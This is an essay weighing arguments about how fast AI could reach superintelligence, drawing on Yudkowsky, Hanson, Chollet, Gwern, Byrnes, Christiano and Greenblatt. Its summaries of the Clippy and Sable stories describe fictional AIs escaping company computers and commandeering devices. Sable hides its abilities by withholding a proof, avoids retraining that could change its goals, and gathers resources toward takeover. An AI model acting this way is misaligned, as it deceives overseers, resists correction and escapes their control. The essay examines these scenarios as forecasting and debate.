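In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge and many specialised components matter more than the basic design of a mind. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better without it. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory had built it. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted such rapid progress and that he lost money betting against it.

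He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that humans still took centuries to learn it from the same rules. This comparison is less favourable to the machine than it sounds. Silver and colleagues write that human knowledge of Go came from millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million. It finished in three days mainly because it could play them so quickly. An AI would have the same advantage in any work it could do entirely on a computer, but not in work that has to wait for the outside world.

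Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. He argued that most useful software combines these tools in complicated ways, and that the human brain may do the same. He thought average progress across all fields was slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

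A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than an extra tool, because it had replaced a complicated combination of tools and performed better. That is a fair point about Go, but Hanson was right that it is little evidence about tasks without a simulator. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. DeepMind's researchers wrote in their 2018 announcement, *AlphaZero*, that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

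Language models have since provided a better test of this dispute. The transformer, a single fairly simple design, now handles programming, translation and mathematics, which counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would require many specialised parts. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are poor evidence that an AI can do without accumulated human knowledge, as AlphaGo Zero did.

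### Chollet's objection

Chollet made a broader case against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a set of problems, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also pointed out that self-improving systems are already common. Better robots help build better robots, and scientific discoveries help scientists make more discoveries. Yet none of these systems has exploded, he argued, because some other part of the system always becomes a bottleneck.

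Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked.) He replied that the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including worlds with no patterns at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns that a general method can learn. His example was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the probability of another head as

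$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule gives one half before any flips and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It starts with no knowledge of a particular coin and soon predicts almost any coin well. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as solving a broader class of problems than this rule, and humans as solving a broader class still. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake human skill at reasoning and science as AlphaGo Zero had overtaken human skill at Go.

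This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible. Chollet's other claim, that self-improving systems progress only linearly, does not fit the exponential growth of the world economy. But his point about bottlenecks is still relevant to how long a takeoff would last. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that some feedback loops are much faster than others. Both replies are true, but neither gives a reason to expect AI research to be one of the fast loops.

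He also challenged the premise that a single system cannot get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs already had, so he asked what would make building an AI different. One answer is the time each trial takes. AlphaZero could finish a game within minutes at most, but a researcher has to train a system with a new learning algorithm to find out whether the algorithm is better. Small tests are quick, though their results may not hold at full scale. General intelligence also has no single score, unlike a game of chess.

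Yudkowsky himself allowed for much of this delay. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still used ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold. The discovery in the one-day story is four to seven years of work for the whole field. At fifty times the speed, it would still take one to two months.

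## A jump inside one training run: Gwern's "Clippy" and the Sable story

AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play within one training run, but only after people had spent years on its algorithm. Two stories describe a similar jump in general intelligence. In each, a company starts a large job on its computers and has a far more capable AI by the next day, without first going through a cycle of research.

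*It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, tries to imagine a very fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tell the story of an AI called Sable. Neither AI is superintelligent after its first night. Gwern's takes about another week to become superintelligent, and Sable takes three years.

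### Clippy's first day

A researcher at a fictional company starts another run of a program called HQU because a reviewer of his paper wants error bars. HQU descends from AutoML-Zero, a real Google project that evolved simple learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. HQU starts with random combinations of operations such as matrix multiplication, tries them on randomised games, and keeps the ones that earn the most reward. It eventually rediscovers neural networks and gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors.

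Gwern considers this feasible because about 1,000 bits are enough to describe a good network completely. But there are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, so a short description isn't necessarily easy to find. This can only work if half-good designs score better than bad ones and so guide the search towards good ones.

The run is small by the company's standards and stays below 50,000 petaflop-days, the level at which companies in the story must report a run in advance. That limit is about $4.3\times10^{24}$ operations, within the range of $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ that Cannell estimated for training a human-level AI. The premise is therefore not absurd, but it is optimistic, because those operations must also cover HQU's search for a learning algorithm.

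The headings in the story mark the time since the start. At one minute, Gwern explains why the run will take less than a day. A network can learn from many examples at once, up to a limit called the critical batch size, beyond which extra examples add little. HQU's tasks are so varied that this limit is very high, so thousands of chips can work in parallel. Gwern cites AlphaZero as a precedent.

By the one-hour mark, HQU has learned how to learn, and the better versions get more computing power and harder tasks, including predicting text, using websites and programming. It also learns to plan inside its own network, like MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which works out the effects of moves without being given the rules. At some point in this hour, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the gains compound. Gwern suggests several possible explanations, including a one-line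 change to the network, a faulty chip, and an old design that researchers had given up on too early.

One day into the training run, HQU "groks" a set of tasks: it abruptly starts to solve a whole class of problems in a new and better way, and it forms the concept of itself as an agent in a world. Experts in the story had expected this only from models at least a hundred times larger. By then HQU programs about as well as the top 1% of programmers, so the run has produced something like an AGI before the takeoff begins.

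### Sudden gains in real training runs

Grokking, in which a network improves after a very long stretch of training that seems to achieve nothing, is a real effect. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. One network memorised the entries it saw within about a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to fill in the missing ones correctly.

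Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network of this kind in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They found that the mechanism for the general rule had been developing gradually before the network's test score improved. So a score can change suddenly even when the network has been changing gradually, and someone with the right measurements could anticipate the sudden change.

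Larger language models have shown abrupt learning too. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that, during a short period near the start of training, models learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The change leaves a visible bump in the error curve, like the small bump that nobody notices in Gwern's story. But this is one basic skill, and a model that has just learned it is still far below human level.

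Other apparent jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

$$p^{10}$$

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, this chance rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Scores will therefore stay near zero and then jump on a test that accepts only perfect answers, but rise steadily on a test that gives credit for each part. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to one model at different points in its training.

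If the argument is right, such jumps are more predictable, but they can still be harmful. A research project can also fail because one essential step goes wrong, so an AI that improves steadily at each step might go quite quickly from rarely finishing a project to usually finishing it.

All of these cases involve single skills or groups of test questions, whereas HQU gains general intelligence overnight. One reason Gwern gives for why it might is that the very large batches kept the run stable from the start. He still treats the event as unlikely and says that HQU "had a bit of luck". Even if each run had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But those runs would probably also produce many smaller successes first, which supports Christiano's view that a slightly worse AGI will come before the AGI that matters.

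### The rest of Clippy's week

HQU comes to believe that it is Clippy, an AI from a story in its training data. It gets out of the company's computers and within days controls about a billion devices.

Clippy's first gains come from search. The first devices it rents have slow connections between them, so they are bad for training but good for exploring many possible plans. According to Gwern, each tenfold increase in computing power for this search adds about 200 Elo points, which raises an even chance of winning to about 75%. A hundredfold increase adds about 400 points, which gives odds of about ten to one, without making the network itself any smarter.

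The billion devices also let Clippy practise on simulated tasks, gaining about 114,000 years of experience per hour. That figure is the total from one hour of practice on each device. The devices then have to exchange what they have learned, which takes several hours each round, so Clippy can build on earlier lessons only a few times a day.

On Tuesday, Clippy starts to train a new model from scratch. Even with all its devices, the usual methods would take decades. But Clippy has now done more research on scaling than all of humanity, and it has found a method that takes days. If "decades" means twenty years and the run takes three days, the new method is about 2,400 times faster. This is almost the same step that made the one-day story circular, because Clippy has had only about two days to do what would take the whole field several years.

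Gwern has a partial answer, because Clippy has half a billion devices for research and can run vast numbers of small experiments at once. Enough copies of a competent researcher might make the discovery without any of them being a genius. But several years of research contain many steps that depend on earlier results, and Gwern doesn't explain how they fit into two days. He also writes that this version of Clippy was good only for basic security research and finding obvious bugs, so it seems unlikely to make the greatest advance in the history of machine learning.

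Gwern's estimate of the total computing power is easier to defend. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, and Clippy spends half a billion devices on research for a week. Relative to HQU, that gives an increase of

$$\frac{5\times10^{8}\times 7}{4096\times 8}\approx 107{,}000$$

Gwern rounds this to 100,000, or 1,000 times the largest earlier training runs. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would take about three years at the present trend, but Clippy gets it in a week by using other people's machines. If training over the internet is as inefficient as Cannell thought, the gain over the largest earlier runs is only 10 to 100 times.

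The new model, Clippy2, is ready by the following Friday. It matches the best humans at almost everything and beats them at most things, and a thousand copies can combine their searches to go much further. The takeoff therefore takes about a week from the start of the original run and includes a second training run and a major discovery as well as the lucky night.

### Sable's sixteen hours

In the Yudkowsky and Soares story, a company called Galvanic sets Sable to work overnight on hard problems in mathematics, including the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859. Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run most large AI models, according to figures from the book quoted in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a video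 version of the story.

Sable has three features that, according to AI in Context, today's best models lack but could plausibly have within a few years. It has a long-term memory, it reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers (vectors) instead of words, and it follows a "parallel scaling law", meaning that it performs better the more machines it runs on at once.

In the book, Sable produces a hundred vectors a second on each GPU, or more than a trillion over the night. If a vector is worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that much. Each GPU produces 5.76 million vectors that night, which would take the same person thirty days. Sable's night is therefore equivalent to 200,000 people thinking for a month each.

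How much Sable can achieve that night depends on how well its 200,000 streams of thought combine. In the book, they are like brains that share their memories, so each can use what the others have learned. This would help a lot with problems that divide into parts. But a chain of reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before can be at most 5.76 million vectors long. That amounts to thirty days of hard thinking, which is enough for some discoveries but probably not for many years' worth, unless each vector holds much more than a word.

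According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable puts about 13,000 parallel thought processes on the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its ways of thinking. After an hour, its reasoning has changed into a new internal language. By morning it could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but it hands in only some smaller results to avoid attention.

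Galvanic's engineers don't train Sable on those results until the next morning. So whatever Sable gains overnight must be in its memory and habits of thought, which makes the night more like a long period of use than a training run. This helps the story, because an AI that can learn a great deal while it works doesn't have to wait for retraining.

A system that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis in a night is superhuman at mathematics, but Sable is not yet a superintelligence. As SuperSummary recounts, Sable soon tries to improve itself and fails, because gradient descent might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It spends the next three years gathering money, computers and influence. Once it fully understands how it works, it rewrites itself and uses each improvement to make the next. It becomes superintelligent only at this point, and molecular nanotechnology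 follows about a week later.

The sixteen hours are therefore only part of a takeoff. For most of the story, Sable is already very capable and uses its abilities to gain resources. It jumps to superintelligence only at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares made the story slow on purpose. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's companion site, explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7, before the escape, to the superintelligence of chapter 9.

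That version would be faster because Sable holds back to keep its goals, while a company with no such concern could retrain it immediately. But each round of retraining would still take time, and the page gives no estimate of the total. It offers two precedents for sudden leaps, the bombing of Hiroshima and the release of ChatGPT. Both are good evidence that an advance can surprise the public, but poor evidence that anyone can make one suddenly. The bomb took years of secret work, and ChatGPT was based on models that OpenAI had been developing for years.

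| Story | Step | Who or what could bring it about | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy | A company runs an evolutionary search for a day | One researcher with a cluster | Path |
| Clippy | The search finds an unusually good design | Luck | Chance |
| Clippy | The network suddenly becomes general | Luck, helped by large batches | Chance |
| Clippy | The AI gains a billion devices | Very skilled human hackers, at a smaller scale | Path, though the scale is doubtful |
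| Clippy | It finds a training method thousands of times faster in two days | A system that does years of research in days | Consequence, unless copying makes up the difference |
| Clippy | It trains a much larger model | Anyone with the method and the devices | Path |
| Sable | Engineers let one mind use 200,000 GPUs | Human researchers | Path |
| Sable | The method works far better than expected | Luck | Chance |
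| Sable | A night of thinking makes Sable superhuman at mathematics | Sable as it was the evening before, if the scaling law holds | Path |
| Sable | Sable understands and rewrites itself after three years | Many copies of a very capable AI | Path |
| Sable | It builds nanotechnology in a week | A superintelligence | Consequence, but after the takeoff |

No step in Sable's takeoff requires a superintelligence before one exists, because Sable has three years in the story for the hardest step, coming to understand itself. Clippy's takeoff is much shorter and does include such a step. If Sable's takeoff lasted only days, the story would need an explanation of how Sable could understand itself that quickly.

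### Whether the book needs a sudden jump

The book's main claim is that people would get only one chance to build a superintelligence safely. Its reviewers have disagreed about whether this depends on a jump like Sable's. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the claim is very hard to believe without "some radical discontinuity", because otherwise people could learn from weaker systems. She objects that the book hardly defends a fast takeoff, and points out that AI progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between a village idiot's level and Einstein's, but they have spent years there.

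This is good evidence against a jump over the whole human range. But it comes from a period when humans did most of the research, so it doesn't rule out faster progress once AIs do that work.

Max Harms of MIRI defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He points out that the story has no intelligence explosion until Sable already controls the planet, a choice he says was meant to show that the book's argument doesn't need one. He compares the new scaling law with earlier breakthroughs such as the transformer, and notes that continuous progress can still be very fast.

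Collier replied in the comments, accepting that "intelligence explosion" was the wrong term but maintaining that the story still depends on a jump, since Sable wakes up overnight with abilities no earlier system had. Another commenter answered that Sable's abilities come from three advances by human engineers, and that OpenAI's models made comparable advances between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On this view, the story is somewhat more abrupt than one should expect, but not magical. A third commenter pointed out that Sable still gains a new way of thinking suddenly, within the night.

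Collier is right that sixteen hours is a very short time for such a change. Harms may still be right that Sable's ability rises smoothly with the number of GPUs. But if it does, Galvanic could have tested Sable on 2,000 GPUs and then 20,000, and made a fair guess about 200,000. Researchers find scaling laws by running tests like these. In the book, nobody knows beforehand what Sable will be able to do, so either Galvanic skipped the tests or Sable's ability began to rise much more steeply beyond the range they covered.

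Another commenter under Harms's essay argued that if no single AI suddenly becomes able to take over the world, no single release has to be perfect. Developers can release a flawed system, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next one, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot became hostile to users in 2023. Others replied that there would still be a first system powerful enough to take control if its developers had made a mistake. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers learn a lot from earlier space missions but still get only one attempt.

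Both sides can be right, because practice on weaker systems makes the critical attempt more likely to succeed, but that attempt is still critical. A faster takeoff leaves less time for practice. If each new release takes six months, Sable's three years allow six rounds of correction and Clippy's week allows none. Those six rounds help only if the developers can see what the AI can do, and Sable hides some of its ability on its first night by withholding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

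## An undiscovered algorithm found by a small team: Byrnes's scenario

*Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), by Steven Byrnes, who studies how a future AI might work like a brain, is the most developed recent case for a very sharp takeoff. In his scenario, a small group of human researchers works out roughly how the brain learns and writes a program that learns the same way. With little further work and few chips, the program becomes superintelligent in a world that still looks much like today's. Unlike the stories of Clippy and Sable, this scenario doesn't depend on one night of computing going far better than anyone expected.

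Byrnes measures the period from when the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant to AGI to the arrival of ASI, which he takes to mean AI that can figure things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Going from AGI to ASI is only the last part of that period, so it would take even less time.

### The four premises

The first premise is that large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their developers add to them. Byrnes thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which quickly teaches them what people already know but gives them no clear way to go much further. He doesn't argue for this premise in the essay and expects events to settle it soon. One commenter asked about training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which might teach a model things that no human knows. Byrnes replied that a weaker claim,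 covering only models up to 2024, would be enough for his purpose there, though he still believed the stronger one. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the stronger claim is harder to accept. If it is false, language models may reach ASI before anyone finds his algorithm.

His second premise is that a far more powerful learning algorithm exists and is fairly simple. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design must fit in a small genome and differs little from that of a chimpanzee's cortex. Yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, and the simulations based on them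 are only toy models.

The third premise is that very little research separates the first impressive version of the new AI from ASI. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, and a team of fifteen could do 30 in two years. He reckons the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models.

The last premise is that the new AI needs very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could run at human speed on something like one gaming processor, and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, so the new AI would take $2\times10^{22}$. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. At about $10^{15}$ operations a second each, they would take 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks he allows for a training run.

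A commenter objected that a gaming processor has far too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. Even a model with a hundredth as many connections, stored at two bits each, would take 250 gigabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32. This is a serious problem for the team in a basement if the program needs to store that much. It matters less for the speed of the takeoff, because about 1,250 H100s hold 100 terabytes and the big laboratories have many more than that. One of them could make the jump even if Byrnes's estimate were a thousand times too low.

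### How little research would remain

Human researchers discover the algorithm in Byrnes's scenario, which he guesses will take them 5 to 25 years, so the circularity objection doesn't apply. The scenario also doesn't need a superintelligence to improve the algorithm afterwards, provided that very little research remains. Most of the argument therefore depends on the third premise.

Byrnes defends it by comparing the new AI with AlphaZero. A language model gets much of its ability by copying people, so reaching human level doesn't show that it can go higher. AlphaZero learned from nothing, and the same method that took it to the level of a skilled human then took it well beyond. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to pass human level in the same way, with more training and a trivial amount of extra research. Its developers could also add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, and let copies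 merge what they had learned. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once the outline of the algorithm was clear.

The number is small partly because of where he starts counting. A new approach will attract little attention or money until it does something that language models can't, and they can already do a lot. Byrnes therefore thinks that most of the work will be over before the new AI looks relevant. As language models improve, a rival has to get further before anyone notices it, so the visible part of its development gets shorter. The takeoff could seem very sudden to outsiders even if the algorithm had developed gradually for a decade.

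It's less clear why the remaining work should be so small. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. A few of them might give an AGI that is very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and the others might take years to find. The commenter argued that evolution searches by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. An incomplete artificial version should therefore also partly work.

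Byrnes answered that an incomplete version would work, but not well enough to do anything that existing AI can't. Another commenter supported him by comparing the algorithm to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder versions that all ran, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing until the last piece is in place. The comparison is fair if researchers copy the brain. If they find the algorithm by experiment, as they have with most of machine learning, they are more likely to build cruder working versions first.

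### Zero to two years

In terms of Bostrom's relation, people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI, is high and rising, but that automated researchers will increase research effort even faster. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be low once somebody has the right algorithm, so the takeoff would be sharp even with an ordinary number of human researchers. Recursive self-improvement could still happen towards the end, but it would only shorten a period that was already short. Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point, because he thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too.

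Byrnes estimates that AI would take between zero and two years to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. Zero means that one training run takes the program past both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. A leading group could deliberately slow down to run tests, but he thinks this would add months at most.

Byrnes assumes that the program learns more than a hundred times as fast as a child, so that a training run takes a couple of weeks. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten twenty years to 73 days, and reaching two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500 times. Byrnes expects researchers to make the algorithm fast early on, while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody would run a year-long experiment if a few months of engineering could shorten it.

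The new ASI would not know everything at first. Byrnes defines intelligence by the ability to work things out, and gives the example of an ASI whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. It would spend a day, the equivalent of months or years at its own speed, reading about cryptocurrency and trying out the code, and would then understand it better than any human expert. This makes a short takeoff easier to believe, because the ASI can do most of its learning afterwards.

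But the program also needs something to learn from on its way to human level and beyond. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times under exact rules. For a brain-like AI, Byrnes suggests simulated rooms with blocks to stack and unrestricted internet access, which he thinks would probably be enough. A commenter doubted that AlphaZero's learning curve carries over to problems where good data arrives slowly. Byrnes agreed that an ASI can't know what it has had no way to find out, but he thinks it could still learn far faster than people from what is available. His reply answers the worry about what an ASI would know, but it doesn't show that a program could get from human level to ASI in a couple of weeks without slow experiments.

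### Why nobody has found it yet

If such a powerful algorithm existed, one might expect somebody to have found it already, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier. As exceptions, he offers wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. One could object that chain reactions had to wait for advances in physics, but he answers that a brain-like algorithm may also depend on an idea nobody has had yet.

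Researchers can search hard for a simple idea and still miss it for a long time. Byrnes's examples of suitcases and baseball bats are weak evidence for this, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving them. His mathematical examples are better. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and a proof could still turn out to be short. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. The cortex is stronger evidence than any of these, since it shows that at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered. But these examples only explain why the discovery might come late, and progress after it could still be slow.

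### Christiano's slower version of every fast takeoff

Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI comes first applies to a fast takeoff driven by any algorithm. He expects the weaker AI to transform the world before a superintelligence exists. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual 3%.

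Yudkowsky wrote his reply in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published it that November. As Yudkowsky and Christiano record, he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended the world. Besides AlphaGo, he cited other inventions whose precursors had no proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. He also could not think of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

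He also gave reasons why weak AI might have little effect on the economy. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went to approval, so designing one faster would have changed little. Companies might also wait for a striking result before their boards agreed to spend $100 million on scaling up. This last point is much less convincing now, because companies have since spent far more than that on systems nowhere near superintelligent.

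Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's point that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not selecting for usefulness. He called it an argument from ignorance, since a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering will be smooth. He is right that the difference alone isn't enough, but his own examples of inventions that arrived suddenly don't show that AI will do so either.

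*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary written for a competition at Berkeley, calls the two camps gradualists and catastrophists. Past AI systems have not settled their disagreement, partly because the two sides measure jumps differently. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky seemed to overestimate how big a jump AlphaGo had been. In another conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames. He thought this would refute Christiano's view of the most advanced AI, if the report was true. But he admitted that he was having trouble finding out how many frames its predecessor MuZero had needed, and nobody can measure the jump without that number.

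Christiano's argument implies that, in Byrnes's scenario, developers can use scale, speed and copying before the algorithm is finished. If an early version lacks some insight, they can make up for it with more chips, so a clumsy AGI that needs many chips would come before an elegant one that needs few. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that researchers can remove only slowly. That bottleneck would have to let the new AI do impressive work while keeping it from becoming ASI through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't see what it could be.

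### Larger clusters first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, writes in the comments under Byrnes's essay that he expects early versions of a brain-like algorithm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. He thinks closing that gap will take a while, so laboratories with huge clusters would be able to use the algorithm long before a small team could. He expects somebody with a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor.

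Byrnes adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how today's language models work, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. In a July 2026 addition, he says it is somewhat misleading to describe their progress as a long series of small algorithmic improvements. To the extent that the description is true, he thinks it reflects language models' reliance on vast data and computing, a reliance that a brain-like AI would not share.

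Greenblatt also thinks the AlphaZero comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and some of them did well by imitating human play. From AlphaGo Zero's training curve, he estimates that ten times the computing raises a program's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. Crossing that gap of 5.5 would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much.

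How long this takes depends on how many chips the first version uses. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s are enough, a 300-fold increase requires 3,000, which a large laboratory could supply the same day. If the first version already fills the largest cluster in the world, nobody has 300 times as many chips. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so the laboratory would wait about two and a half years for a factor of 300 and more than four and a half for 38,000. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether the first version needs little compute, but not on whether it can run on a gaming processor.

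Greenblatt thinks that developers would also combine early versions with language models, or train them partly by imitation, which would bring useful results sooner and smooth the takeoff. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate starts repeating it, and he thinks this reflex would get in the way of understanding. But Greenblatt points out that developers only need some way to use human data, which doesn't have to be pure imitation. They seem likely to find one, so Byrnes's AI would probably not remain obscure until the last moment, at least if its developers wanted it to be useful.

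### Language models as the discoverers

Another objection is that language-model agents will find the new algorithm before people do, which would make Byrnes's scenario a version of the familiar one in which AI does AI research. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way search engines and programming libraries have. He says that even if he is wrong, he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

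His reply is reasonable, because the third premise is about how much work remains, not who does it. But the takeoff would be faster if AI did the work. A thousand copies of a competent AI researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do thirty person-years of work in just over a day, if the work divides well and experiments don't hold it up. Most of the takeoff would then be the couple of weeks of training. The AI researchers would exist before the discovery, so doing the research this way doesn't require a superintelligence. It does require language models to become good researchers, which Byrnes denies, and very little research to remain, which most people who expect automated research deny.

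### How many breakthroughs remain

In a TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away. The difference between zero and one matters because, if no breakthrough remains, AI will improve through larger training runs and many small changes. Progress could still be very fast, but each model would be only somewhat better than the last.

If such an algorithm remains to be found, the first AI to include it could also do everything that language models already do better than people. It might have an encyclopaedic memory and superhuman speed from its first day, and lack only practice with the new ability, so a modest discovery could produce a large jump. However, the first version of a new method usually works badly, and laboratories test it on small models before they spend money on a large one. If a crude version adds only a little to a language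 model, developers will see the improvement coming. Combining the new method with existing models could therefore make the takeoff smoother or sharper, depending on how well the crude version works.

Greenblatt gives rough odds for several of these possibilities in the same comments.

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or their equivalent, goes from unimpressive AI to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | About 3% |
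| A sudden algorithmic advance causes a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| Such a jump happens at any point before extreme superintelligence | About 20% |
| Language models are the main route to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035 | About 65% |
| Scaling language models is basically enough to produce ASI | About 30% |

Greenblatt's 3% estimate is conditional on other groups not deliberately holding back, for example because of government rules. He says it reflects his own view of the arguments, and that he would forecast a little higher out of respect for people who think the event more likely. He also regards the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, by a factor of about two to one. That would reduce 50% confidence in Byrnes's side to 33%, but 90% confidence only to 82%.

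The 10% and 20% estimates are for something less extreme than a complete takeoff. Greenblatt equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which would take about 2.6 years at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. If each tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations, a 400-fold increase would take an AI from the level of the median human to about 3 standard deviations above it, still short of the best humans. If each tenfold increase adds 4 standard deviations, the top of his range for AlphaZero, the AI would end up more than 10 standard deviations above the median, far beyond any human.

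Greenblatt can imagine returns of 4 to 6 standard deviations at the point of AGI, partly because he thinks a human brain scaled up tenfold might gain about 4 standard deviations in IQ. Even then, he expects AI to take months or perhaps weeks, not days, to pass through the human range.

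## Automated research on a fixed stock of chips: the software intelligence explosion

Byrnes's scenario depends on one algorithm that nobody has found yet. A takeoff could also come from ordinary progress if AI took over AI research. AI systems would find better training methods, cleaner data and faster code, as human researchers do now. Each improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. If progress keeps accelerating like this while the number of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

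*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the period from when AI can do every task in AI research to when it is significantly superhuman. That end point is looser than the definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues use. The report holds the number of chips constant to find out how far software could go alone. Chip factories take years to build, but a laboratory can use a better program almost at once.

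### Where the researchers come from

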